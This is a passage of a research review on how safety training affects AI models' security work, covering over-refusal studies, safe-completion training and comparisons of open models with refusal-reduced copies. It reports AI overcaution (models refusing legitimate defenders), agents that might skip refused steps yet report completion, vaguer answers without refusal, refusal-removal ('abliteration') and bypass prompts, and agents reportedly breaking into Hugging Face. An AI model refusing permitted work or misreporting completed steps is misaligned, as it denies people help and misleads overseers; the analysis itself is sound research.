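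Most of the protection for coding seems to come from practising reasoning problems rather than from correcting the direction of the updates. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.1% on LiveCodeBench without the reasoning problems and 32.5% without the correction. The second score is only about two problems lower than with the full method.

Peng and colleagues also mixed safety and reasoning tasks, in a method called RECAP. They used 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, they started the model's reasoning with a flawed passage it had not written. The passage went along with the request if it was harmful and rejected it if it was harmless. The model earned a high reward only if it then departed from the passage's reasoning.

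After training, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved from 81.0% to 83.6% on MATH-500 and from 90.3% to 93.7% on GSM8K, and its AIME24 score stayed the same. Its share of safe responses to directly harmful requests rose from 57.8% to 99.7%. The 14-billion-parameter model changed similarly. However, the training problems came from the same two collections as the MATH-500 and GSM8K tests, so practice on similar problems may have hidden a loss caused by safety training. Peng and colleagues did not test coding.

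Some reports of preserved reasoning use a different comparison. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) found higher scores on four reasoning tests after adding a component that discourages unsafe thoughts and unsafe answers together. But the version without this component, used as the baseline, had already had safety training, so the result doesn't show whether the finished model reasons as well as the original.

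Wang and colleagues surveyed research up to June 2025 and judged that the available remedies reduced the loss but still left a slight one. Later methods have eliminated it on some sets of tests, most clearly when Xie and colleagues combined rewritten data with LoRA. For hard programming, the best results come from SafeChain, which left LiveCodeBench scores unchanged but improved safety only modestly, and from Sun, who found small improvements at two of three model sizes. To protect security analysis, a developer would need to include it among the reasoning problems used in safety training and test it separately afterwards.

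## Refusals of legitimate security work

A model that can explain exactly how a piece of malware works may still refuse to do so for someone trying to remove it. This is over-refusal, or declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. It lowers a model's coverage even if the answers it does give are as good as ever. Security work is especially prone to over-refusal because defenders have to ask about attacks.

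### Why models refuse harmless requests

Traditional refusal training rewards a model for answering safe requests and declining unsafe ones. The model can't check who sent a request or why, so it has to judge from the wording. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this training teaches a model when to refuse rather than what makes an answer dangerous. They used two wordings to ask o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained this way, for the same figures about igniting fireworks electrically. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when asked how to light the material from a distance.

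The mix of training examples can also make a model refuse too many requests. Suppose 90 of 100 training requests containing the word "payload" are harmful, but only one in 20 real users who write that word is an attacker (both figures are invented). A model that learns to refuse such requests turns away 19 legitimate users for every attacker. Adding harmless examples that contain the word would correct this, but developers have to think of them in advance.

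Even ten example refusals can make a model overcautious, as Xie and colleagues found.

### Tests of over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared their test with older ones by running the same models on each.

| Test | Harmless requests | Written by | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | People | 12.1% |
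| OR-Bench | 80,000 | Language models | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | 16,000 | Language models | 40.5% |

These rates reflect how difficult each test is, not how often models refuse users in practice. To build FalseReject, researchers had one model write requests that sounded as harmful as possible, then kept only those that at least one of several other models refused. People then checked that a model could safely answer each of the 1,100 requests in the final test.

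FalseReject tested 29 models released up to early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of its requests, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied more often than one with 405 billion (78.4% against 56.3%). These scores are out of date, but they suggest that over-refusal depended more on how a developer trained a model than on how large or capable it was.

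FORTRESS, another test from 2025, measures over-refusal and successful jailbreaks together, so a model can't do well just by refusing everything. CyberSecEval 2, from 2024, reports a false refusal rate for cybersecurity requests, but the requests are synthetic.

### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI data company Scale AI, examines how three models from 2024 responded to 2,390 real requests that students made while defending their systems.

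| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| With a security term such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such a term | 11.2% |
| Stating authorisation | 21.8% |
| Not stating it | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
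| Log analysis | 0% |

All the students had a legitimate purpose, so each refusal left a defender with less help. Some refusals were still reasonable, because the purpose wasn't visible to the model. One request, for example, was for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network.

The refusal counts are less certain than they look, because a program labelled a response as a refusal if it contained certain phrases. These included "I'm unable to", but also "could be used for" and "potentially malicious", which might easily appear in a helpful answer about malware.

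Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. They labelled 70 as refusals, while the program had labelled 100, and their labels matched the program's on 160 responses. So 35 of the program's 100 refusals were not refusals, and it missed five real ones. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

However, the program flagged half of this sample but only 12% of the full collection. If the sample's error rates for flagged and unflagged responses hold across the full collection, 189 of the 291 flagged responses (65%) were real refusals, as were 105 of the other 2,099 (5%). The total would be 294, almost the same as the 291 reported. The overall rate may therefore be about right, even though many individual labels are wrong.

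Comparisons between tasks are less reliable because the misleading phrases are more likely to appear in some subjects than in others. This could help explain the most surprising result, the 43.8% for system hardening. Hardening means closing unneeded services and tightening settings, which resembles an attack much less than malware analysis does, but an answer about it would often warn that a service "could be used for" an attack.

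### Do models react to words or to meaning?

Requests with security terms were refused 2.72 times as often as those without. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but the requests appear to have been sorted only by whether they contained one of 11 listed words. Some of the difference may therefore come from riskier tasks rather than from the words themselves.

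The researchers themselves rejected the idea that models just react to keywords. They converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and trained a classifier to predict from it whether a model would refuse. They measured its success by the area under the curve, or AUC. If $s(x)$ is the classifier's score for request $x$, then

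$$\mathrm{AUC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{refused}})>s(x_{\text{answered}})\big)$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The classifier's AUC was 0.827 with embeddings, but 0.572 when its only input was whether a request contained a security term or a statement of authorisation.

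Refused requests also tended to be similar in meaning. On average, 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused request were also refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered request. The researchers infer that the models had learned to refuse requests close in meaning to harmful content, which include much defensive work.

The low score for keywords is weaker evidence than it seems. The published rates imply that only about 118 requests contained one of the 11 words and that models refused 36 of them. The other 255 refusals involved none of the words. For a feature that is either present or absent,

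$$\mathrm{AUC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(P(\text{term}\mid\text{refused})-P(\text{term}\mid\text{answered})\big)$$

About 12.4% of refused requests and 3.9% of answered ones contained a listed word, which gives an AUC of 0.54. The AUC can't be much higher when the words are this rare, however strongly they affect whether a model refuses.

The results show that those 11 words can't explain most of the refusals. But an embedding also reflects words that were not on the list, such as "ransomware" and "password". A better test would give a classifier every word in each request and see whether it came close to 0.827. Students in the same competition may also have asked nearly identical questions, which would make refusals easier to predict from similar requests.

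### Why stating authorisation may not help

In this study, students who explained that their work was part of an authorised competition got less help than those who didn't. When a request contained both a security term and a statement of authorisation, the refusal rate was 50%, though the published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests.

The labels are a problem here too. The researchers searched for phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side) and "authorized", but also for weaker signs such as "our network" and "defender". A request about switching off Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, may therefore have counted as a statement of authorisation.

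To check whether the statements caused refusals, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite requests without them. The refusal rate for these requests fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. For instance, Llama refused to write the password-testing program for "a cybersecurity competition try-out" but complied when the rewritten request called the event a "challenge".

This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers rewrote requests that models had refused, but a model with some randomness in its answers would accept some of those on a second attempt even with the same wording. They don't report resubmitting the original requests for comparison. The fall is also small, from about 29 refusals to 18.

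Campbell and colleagues offer two reasons why a model might react badly to such statements. A justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people who attempt jailbreaks often claim to be security researchers. They regard either reaction as a failure to take authorisation into account. But it could also be a reasonable inference. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{defender}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{defender})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{attacker})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{defender})}$$

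Fewer than 6% of the students' requests contained anything the researchers counted as a claim of authorisation. If, hypothetically, 20% of attackers' requests contained one, a claim would more than triple the odds that the sender was an attacker. A claim helps defenders only if attackers find it hard to make, which is why some developers now verify users' identities instead.

Newer models may respond differently to claims of authorisation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Anthropic considers this a step backwards, because an attacker can make the same claims.

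### What refusals cost an automated defender

A person whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals are a bigger problem for an agent, a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, because it might skip the refused step and still report that the job was complete. Developers also often state in an agent's instructions that it is authorised to investigate attacks, which might lead to more refusals if the study's finding about authorisation is correct.

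Suppose an agent has to analyse some malware and then harden the computer it infected. If refusals of the two steps are independent and occur at the study's rates, the chance that the agent gets through both is

$$(1-0.343)\times(1-0.438)=0.657\times0.562\approx 0.37$$

So the agent would finish the job only 37% of the time, even if it did each step perfectly once it started.

The two refusals may well be related, since both steps concern the same incident. The chance of completing a job could be as high as 56% if the model tended to refuse both steps of the same jobs, or as low as 22% if it tended to refuse one step in some jobs and the other step in different jobs. Errors in the labels add to the uncertainty.

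Retrying refused requests would help a lot. If the agent can rephrase each refused request once, and the new version has the same independent chance of success, the two steps succeed 88% and 81% of the time, so the agent completes 71% of jobs. Whether an agent can retry depends on the software around the model, which a developer can set up to detect a refusal and then try again or call in a person.

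### Few refusals in ordinary coding and mathematics

Models rarely refuse the questions in standard technical tests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) measured refusal rates while comparing several ways to make a model stop partway through a harmful answer. The table shows how often each method refused or flagged harmless requests when used with Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters.

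| Method | HumanEval | MATH | MMLU | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Deep Alignment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| Self-Defense | 0.6% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Any-Depth Alignment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Deep Alignment trains a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Self-Defense prompts the model to judge whether what it has written so far is harmful. Llama Guard 4 is a separate safety classifier. Any-Depth Alignment leaves the model's weights unchanged. It inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then uses the model's internal signals at that point to judge whether the answer is harmful.

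Some safety methods interfere with ordinary work. Llama Guard 4 flagged about 11 of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval and 13.2% of the general knowledge questions in MMLU. *Any-Depth Alignment* also reports that Deep Alignment often led to double-digit refusal rates on harmless requests. With Gemma, the rate reached double digits only on XSTest, where the model refused even more often without Deep Alignment. The problem was probably worse with Llama 2, the other model the researchers tested with this method.

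The contrast between the tests matters more for security work. Without any added method, Gemma refused none of the programming or mathematics problems but one in seven of XSTest's harmless requests. A developer who ran only standard coding tests would miss this over-refusal.

### Training models to refuse less

One remedy is to train models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. *FalseReject* includes 15,000 of these with example answers. Each answer sets out the safe and unsafe readings of the request, responds helpfully to the safe one, and explains the concern about the unsafe one.

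To test this, the researchers trained base models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples of their own. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which was not trained as a reasoning model in this experiment. The two over-refusal rows show the share of harmless requests that received at least a partial answer. OR-Bench-Hard contains the OR-Bench requests that models refuse most.

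| Test | General examples only | With FalseReject examples |
|---|---|---|
| FalseReject | 57.4% | 98.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 44.6% | 64.7% |
| Harmful requests handled safely (AdvBench) | 100% | 100% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 51.3% | 51.5% |

Over-refusal fell sharply without any loss of safety or mathematical ability on these tests. The improvement was twice as large on FalseReject, the researchers' own test, as on OR-Bench-Hard, so the model probably learned some habits that suit FalseReject. Partial answers also counted as successes, and the training examples taught the model to give them. An analyst who needs working code to test a patch may get little use from an answer that covers only the safer part of a request.

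OpenAI's remedy, called safe completions, rewards a model for the content of its answer instead of its decision to answer or refuse. The model first learns by imitation to choose between answering directly, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with suggestions for safer alternatives. In reinforcement learning, its reward is then

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the answer is and $s$ is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks for code that exploits a flaw. A complete exploit might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, and earn 0.1. An explanation of the flaw and how to repair it might score 0.6 and 1, and earn 0.6. (These scores are invented.) The model therefore learns to help as much as the policy permits.

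Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training, using two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. People judged the versions' answers to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, including harmless and dual-use ones. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, did similarly well against o3, though the two models differ in many other ways.

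These gains probably overstate the benefit to defenders. When a language model graded answers to about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users, safe completions improved helpfulness only slightly on harmless and dual-use requests. The largest improvement, more than a point on a four-point scale, was on malicious requests, where the model now explained its refusal and suggested alternatives. The published results also don't separate cybersecurity from other illicit behaviour.

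Another problem is that the study averaged helpfulness scores only over answers that the grader judged safe. In the fireworks example, o3 gave the figures, while GPT-5 withheld them and recommended safety standards and the manufacturer's data instead. A professional who needed the figures would find GPT-5 less helpful. But if the grader judged o3's answer unsafe, the average would exclude it and would not reflect this loss of helpfulness. Safe completions can reduce refusals by replacing them with less detailed answers, but those answers may still omit what a professional needs.

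A third approach adds safety guidance only while a model is writing. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, run a small safety-trained model alongside the main one. Their system keeps a running total of how much the two models disagree about the next word, and steps in only when the total passes a threshold. It then chooses from the adjusted probabilities

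$$\tilde p = p_{\text{main}} + \alpha\,(p_{\text{safe}} - p_{\text{main}})$$

The main model rates the request's risk before it starts writing. If the rating is above 5 out of 10, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the safety-trained model largely decides each word. Otherwise, $\alpha$ is 0.1. This should have little effect on most ordinary requests, but a defender's question about malware could still get a high rating because it resembles an attacker's.

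### Over-refusal in 2026

Recent Claude models rarely refuse legitimate security requests in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic gave four models 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones, such as scanning a network or testing a website for vulnerabilities. The models worked as coding agents with Anthropic's standard instructions. The researchers ran each request ten times and switched off the separate classifiers that can also block requests in normal use.

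| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Opus 5 assisted with the most legitimate requests but also refused the fewest malicious ones. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 refused malicious requests equally often, but Sonnet 5 failed to assist with about three times as many legitimate ones. A model can therefore become better at telling the two apart, rather than just more or less cautious. Progress is uneven, though. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more often. The same month, it described over-refusal by Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, as very low on subjects such as users' wellbeing and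 political bias.

These rates are far below the 19.5% that Campbell and colleagues found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the comparison doesn't measure how much Claude has improved. Anthropic chose requests that its policy permits, whereas the students asked for whatever they needed, and Campbell's program also mislabelled some answers as refusals.

Even a low failure rate can matter to an agent that makes many requests. If Mythos 5.1 failed at random on 1.6% of legitimate requests, it would complete a series of 20 without a failure only 72% of the time. But its failures may not be random, since it would also score 98.4% if it failed one of the 61 requests every time and never failed the others. In that case, analysts who needed that one kind of help would never get it, and most analysts would not notice a problem.

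OpenAI also trained its next model, Astra, to refuse harmful security requests more reliably after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests in one of OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test doesn't show how often Astra refuses legitimate requests from defenders.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. That result covers difficult requests in general and may not hold for security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged its limits on Astra's security abilities would also prevent some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies to repair vulnerabilities.

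## Weaker answers without a refusal: matched tests on finding and fixing vulnerabilities

A model can also agree to help with security work and then give a worse answer than it could have. In one experiment, an agent running an open Google model had to find a flaw that let users access files outside their permitted folder. It opened the right file and wrote a plausible report, but blamed the function `read_user_file` when the flaw was in `open_user_file`.

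Every model makes mistakes like this. To find out whether safety tuning makes them more common, researchers need a closely matched model for comparison.

### Testing a model against its own copy

The closest comparison available to outsiders is between an open model and a copy of it modified to refuse less. The two share the same architecture, size and earlier training. Researchers call this a same-lineage comparison.

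However, this comparison measures only part of the effect of safety tuning, because the copy comes from the finished model and inherits any loss of skill that the tuning caused. Suppose safety tuning lowers a model's score on finding flaws by five points, three from lost knowledge of relevant patterns and two from reluctance to be specific. A copy without the reluctance would score two points higher than the original, and the comparison would not detect the other three.

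It can also overestimate the effect of caution, because weakening a model's refusals may change other abilities that contribute to the difference.

### Finding and classifying flaws

Li and colleagues used this design to test Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, and Qwen3.6, an open Alibaba model with 27 billion. They ran each original model and its copy with the same prompts, software and settings. All the tasks were defensive, and they were worded in three ways. The neutral wording asked for an ordinary code review. The authorised wording added that this was an internal security review with permission to inspect the code. The third wording used professional terms such as "exploitability".

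The models had to decide whether a piece of code was vulnerable, name the type of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue, and point to the vulnerable lines. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, counting unusable answers as wrong. An answer about lines was correct if the model's first choice was a vulnerable line. The "security" columns average the results for the authorised wording and the wording with security terms.

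| Task and pair | Original, neutral | Copy, neutral | Original, security | Copy, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable or not, Gemma | 59.8 | 56.6 | 57.7 | 57.5 |
| Vulnerable or not, Qwen | 57.8 | 54.8 | 54.6 | 57.8 |
| Type of weakness, Gemma | 23.0 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 18.8 |
| Type of weakness, Qwen | 12.0 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| Vulnerable line, Gemma | 10.6 | 11.9 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| Vulnerable line, Qwen | 6.6 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 5.4 |

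Both versions of Gemma gave usable answers to about 97% of these requests, so nearly all of the difference between them is in answer quality, not refusals. When judging whether code was vulnerable, the Qwen copy gave fewer usable answers than the original (91.7% against 96.6%), the opposite of what one would expect if refusals were the problem. Among usable answers, the copy was right 62.0% of the time and the original 57.7%, though the two sets of answers covered slightly different code.

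Under neutral wording, both original models were better than their copies at recognising vulnerable code. The original Gemma was also better at naming the type of weakness, by five points, or 20 of 400 answers. Neither version did very well on the yes-or-no question of whether code was vulnerable, where guessing would score 50% if half the samples were vulnerable.

The copies did better at locating vulnerable lines, whichever wording the researchers used. Qwen's copy put a vulnerable line first in 146 of 2,100 attempts, compared with 86 for the original. Gemma's copy did so in 212 attempts, compared with 189 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

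Li and colleagues also scored the full list of lines that each model gave, using a measure called F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the listed lines that were vulnerable, and $R$ is the share of the vulnerable lines that the model listed. If two lines are vulnerable and a model lists five lines, including one of those two, then $P=0.2$, $R=0.5$ and $F_1\approx0.29$. The copies did better than the originals, though all four models usually failed the task. The average $F_1$ was 3.8% for the original Gemma and 4.0% for its copy, and 2.1% for the original Qwen and 3.9% for its copy.

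Neither model in the Gemma pair was clearly better at a harder version of the task, which was to find the lines that caused a flaw, such as the place where a check was missing. The original's first choice was right in 53 of 180 cases and the copy's in 51, but the copy had a slightly higher F1 (10.1% against 9.3%).

### Writing repairs in Java

The largest difference appeared when Li and colleagues asked the Gemma pair to repair flaws. They asked each model to patch 59 real vulnerabilities in Java projects, using all three wordings for each, which made 177 tasks per model. A program then ran a series of checks on each patch.

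| Stage reached | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Response contains a usable patch | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
| Patch fits the existing code | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
| Patched project compiles | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
| Patch blocks the known way to trigger the flaw | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| Project passes all its tests | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

The copy produced 3.6 times as many patches that compiled, mostly because it gave 2.3 times as many usable patches. Its usable patches were also 1.6 times as likely to compile. Roughly one in five of the compiled patches from each model blocked the flaw.

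Much of the gap therefore comes from fewer usable responses rather than lower quality among the usable ones. The unusable responses were not necessarily refusals, since general advice and code that the program couldn't read as a patch also counted as unusable.

There were too few complete repairs to rank the models. If both models were equally likely to succeed and their successes were independent, eight successes would split six to two or more unevenly about 29% of the time.

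The wording of the request greatly affected how many usable patches the original produced. For the 59 vulnerabilities, it produced 32 under neutral wording, 13 when the request mentioned authorisation, and 8 when it contained security terms. The copy produced 40 under neutral wording and an average of 40 under the other two. Mentioning authorisation thus made the original less useful, much as it was associated with more refusals among the students that Campbell and colleagues studied.

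This contrast is better evidence against safety tuning than the overall gap. If editing had simply made the copy better at Java, the copy should have had a similar advantage under every wording. One can remove such a general advantage by subtracting the change in the original's score from the change in the copy's:

$$(C_{\text{security}}-C_{\text{neutral}})-(O_{\text{security}}-O_{\text{neutral}})$$

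Here $C$ and $O$ are the percentages of tasks on which the copy and the original gave a usable patch. The result is $(67.8-67.8)-(17.8-54.2)$, or about 36 points. This large loss appears only when the request sounds like security work, as one would expect from a model trained to be wary of such requests.

For locating vulnerable lines, however, security wording lowered the copies' scores slightly more than the originals'. The difference was 0.3 points for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen. The copies were better at this task even when the request didn't sound dangerous, so their advantage may well be a side effect of the editing. For naming the type of weakness, the same calculation suggests a loss of 6.4 points in Gemma and none in Qwen.

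### Repairs under neutral wording in three languages

If safety tuning had damaged the original Gemma's ability to write patches in general, the copy should also have done better on requests without security language. Li and colleagues tested this by giving both versions neutral requests to repair flaws in Python, C, C++ and Java.

| Language | Tasks | Usable patches, original | Usable patches, copy | Successful repairs, original | Successful repairs, copy |
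|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 59 | 32 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Python | 71 | 68 | 61 | 6 | 5 |
| C and C++ | 65 | 62 | 54 | 7 | 4 |
| All | 195 | 162 | 155 | 15 | 10 |

The original did at least as well as the copy overall and made more successful repairs in every language, but its lead of 15 to 10 could be luck. Even if it had repaired everything the copy did plus five more, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. Still, there is no sign here that the original was worse at repairing code when the request was phrased as ordinary maintenance.

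Li and colleagues didn't test Python or C with security wording, and they didn't test Qwen on repairs at all. The evidence that security wording suppresses patches therefore comes from one model and one programming language.

### How much wording changes an answer

Wording can also affect answers in ways that have little to do with refusal. Li and colleagues gave the Gemma pair 397 pieces of code to classify and gradually added security terms to the request. The original named a different type of weakness than it had under neutral wording in 28% to 33% of cases, depending on how many terms the request contained. The copy changed its answer in about 29%, so reducing refusals had not made the model's answers much more consistent.

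Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found similar instability in all eight models they tested. They changed only the information around each piece of code. Some prompts attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a junior developer. Others asked the model either to check that the code met security standards or to look for threats, and others supplied a verdict from an earlier scan. The phrasing of the task had the largest average effect on the models' verdicts (33.2%), followed by the earlier verdict (23.5%) and the code author's reputation (18.4%).

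Alarming prompts made the models flag more of the vulnerable code but also more of the safe code, so the share of correct warnings hardly changed and the models were no better at finding flaws. They often switched their verdict to "vulnerable" but could not identify the flaw. More urgent wording therefore won't solve the problem for an analyst. When a verdict changes after a change in wording, safety tuning isn't necessarily the cause.

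The rest of a conversation also affects how a model answers. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) distinguished full answers from what they call bounded assistance, which is useful but withholds important practical detail. Safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues studied, encourages such answers. Yang's team put 50 real security questions whose purpose was unclear to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each question by itself, then again after an invented conversation in which the assistant had twice refused or twice answered the same question.

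The models gave full answers 75.3% of the time when asked directly, 57.8% after the invented refusals and 81.0% after the invented answers. The other responses included refusals and filter blocks as well as bounded answers, so the drop after invented refusals was only partly due to weaker answers. In a smaller test of 20 questions, models gave 67 full answers out of 160 after refusals, compared with 108 after an assistant had helped with something unrelated.

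Earlier refusals affected clearly harmless requests much less, and 397 out of 400 still received full answers. After a refusal, a defender may do better to start a new conversation before asking a question that could be misread.

### Agents that failed without refusing

In the studies so far, each model wrote one response to each request. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested models that worked over many steps and could read files, run commands and write a report. The 30 tasks used small programs with planted flaws. Depending on the task, the agent had to locate a flaw, check whether an attacker could reach it, show that it could be triggered, confirm that a patch worked, or write a report about it.

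The researchers compared four open models with copies modified to refuse less often, running each model five times on every task. Including some extra runs to test different prompts, the total was 1,500. They also gave every pair 20 ordinary coding tasks, five times each. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Pair | Original, security | Copy, security | Original, ordinary coding | Copy, ordinary coding |
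|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0% | 10.7% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The larger Gemma succeeded in 1 of 150 security runs, and its copy succeeded in 21. Neither version refused anything. The original read the relevant code but wrote less specific reports. It named the expected function or other program element in 41% of runs, compared with 81% for the copy. The mistake about `open_user_file` came from one of the original's runs, and the copy named the right function in the same task.

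Two prompt changes suggest that the larger Gemma wasn't deliberately holding back, although this at first looks like a clear case of hidden damage from safety tuning. When told that its work was local, authorised and defensive, the model failed all 150 runs. A prompt designed to get around refusals produced only one success. If the model had been holding back, at least one of these prompts would probably have made a noticeable difference.

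In the other two pairs, the original succeeded more often than the copy. Qwen's copy succeeded in three runs and the original in eight, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama's copy never succeeded, mostly because it couldn't use the tools properly. It had tool failures in 124 of its 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original.

### Four conditions for blaming safety tuning

David and Gervais set four conditions that their results would have to meet before they blamed a loss in security work on safety tuning:

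1. The copy succeeds more often than the original on the same tasks.
2. The original refuses more, holds back more actions, or leaves out more security-specific work.
3. The original fails at steps that the security work requires, and not just at general planning or using tools.
4. Ordinary coding tasks don't show a comparable gap.

Both Gemma pairs fail the last condition. The larger model's copy scored 13 points higher than the other version on security tasks but 39 points higher on ordinary coding, where a cautious model had nothing to avoid. The ordinary coding gap could be wider partly because those tasks were easier for the copy, but a gap anywhere near that size still suggests a general difference between the two versions.

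The Gemma results also give little support for the second condition, because the larger model did not refuse and the researchers found no sign that it held back any action. Qwen and Llama do not meet the first condition, because the original models did better than the copies.

Failing the last condition doesn't rule out harm from safety tuning, which could make a model vaguer about all kinds of code. But the ordinary coding tests remove the main reason to think Gemma was weaker specifically because the work concerned security. Li and colleagues had no equivalent test of ordinary programming, although their neutral wording serves a similar purpose.

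### Other explanations for the gaps

Zero successes in 100 ordinary coding runs is an implausible result for Gemma 4 31B. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* reports that the model solves 80.0% of the contest problems in a recent version of LiveCodeBench and completes 86.4% of tasks in a test of tool use in retail customer service. Google measured these scores with the model's reasoning mode on, which helps a great deal, but a model this capable should still manage some short repairs. Its complete failure suggests that something in the experiment didn't suit it.

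The format for using tools is one possible cause of the gap. David and Gervais required agents to write their actions in JSON, a common data format, and first used a strict program that rejected anything else. On a sample of ten tasks, the original Gemma had tool failures in all 50 runs, while its copy had them in only one. The researchers then used a program that corrected some common errors. This eliminated the tool failures, but the original still succeeded in none of the 50 runs, while the copy's successes rose from five to ten. Formatting errors therefore explain the original's early failures but not the whole gap.

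Gemma 4 normally uses its own non-JSON format for tools. In *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, a discussion on a Hugging Face forum, users describe tool errors in several popular programs for running the model. They also mention compressed versions that contain outdated chat templates, the rules for turning a conversation into the text a model receives. Forum reports are weak evidence about any particular experiment, but these describe how two versions of a model could perform very differently with the same skill.

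Fafuła (2026) caught this problem in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* ("abliteration" is a nickname for one way of reducing refusals). Fafuła asked original and refusal-reduced versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model to predict whether share prices would rise or fall. The refusal-reduced Gemma came with an older chat template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded its results and reran the test with the original's template.

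The clean results still showed side effects. The original models never refused to make a prediction, so there was no reluctance to remove, yet the Gemma copy predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the Qwen copy 7.4 points more often. The Gemma copy's stated confidence was slightly lower than its original's, while the Qwen copy's was higher. A security model with similar side effects might flag more or less code as vulnerable for reasons unrelated to its ability to analyse the code.

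Reducing refusals can also make a model less capable. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compared four reasoning models before and after weakening their refusals, using three tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. If Li's copies lost ability in the same way, their results would understate how much caution reduces performance. That loss could also explain why the original Gemma made more successful repairs under neutral wording.

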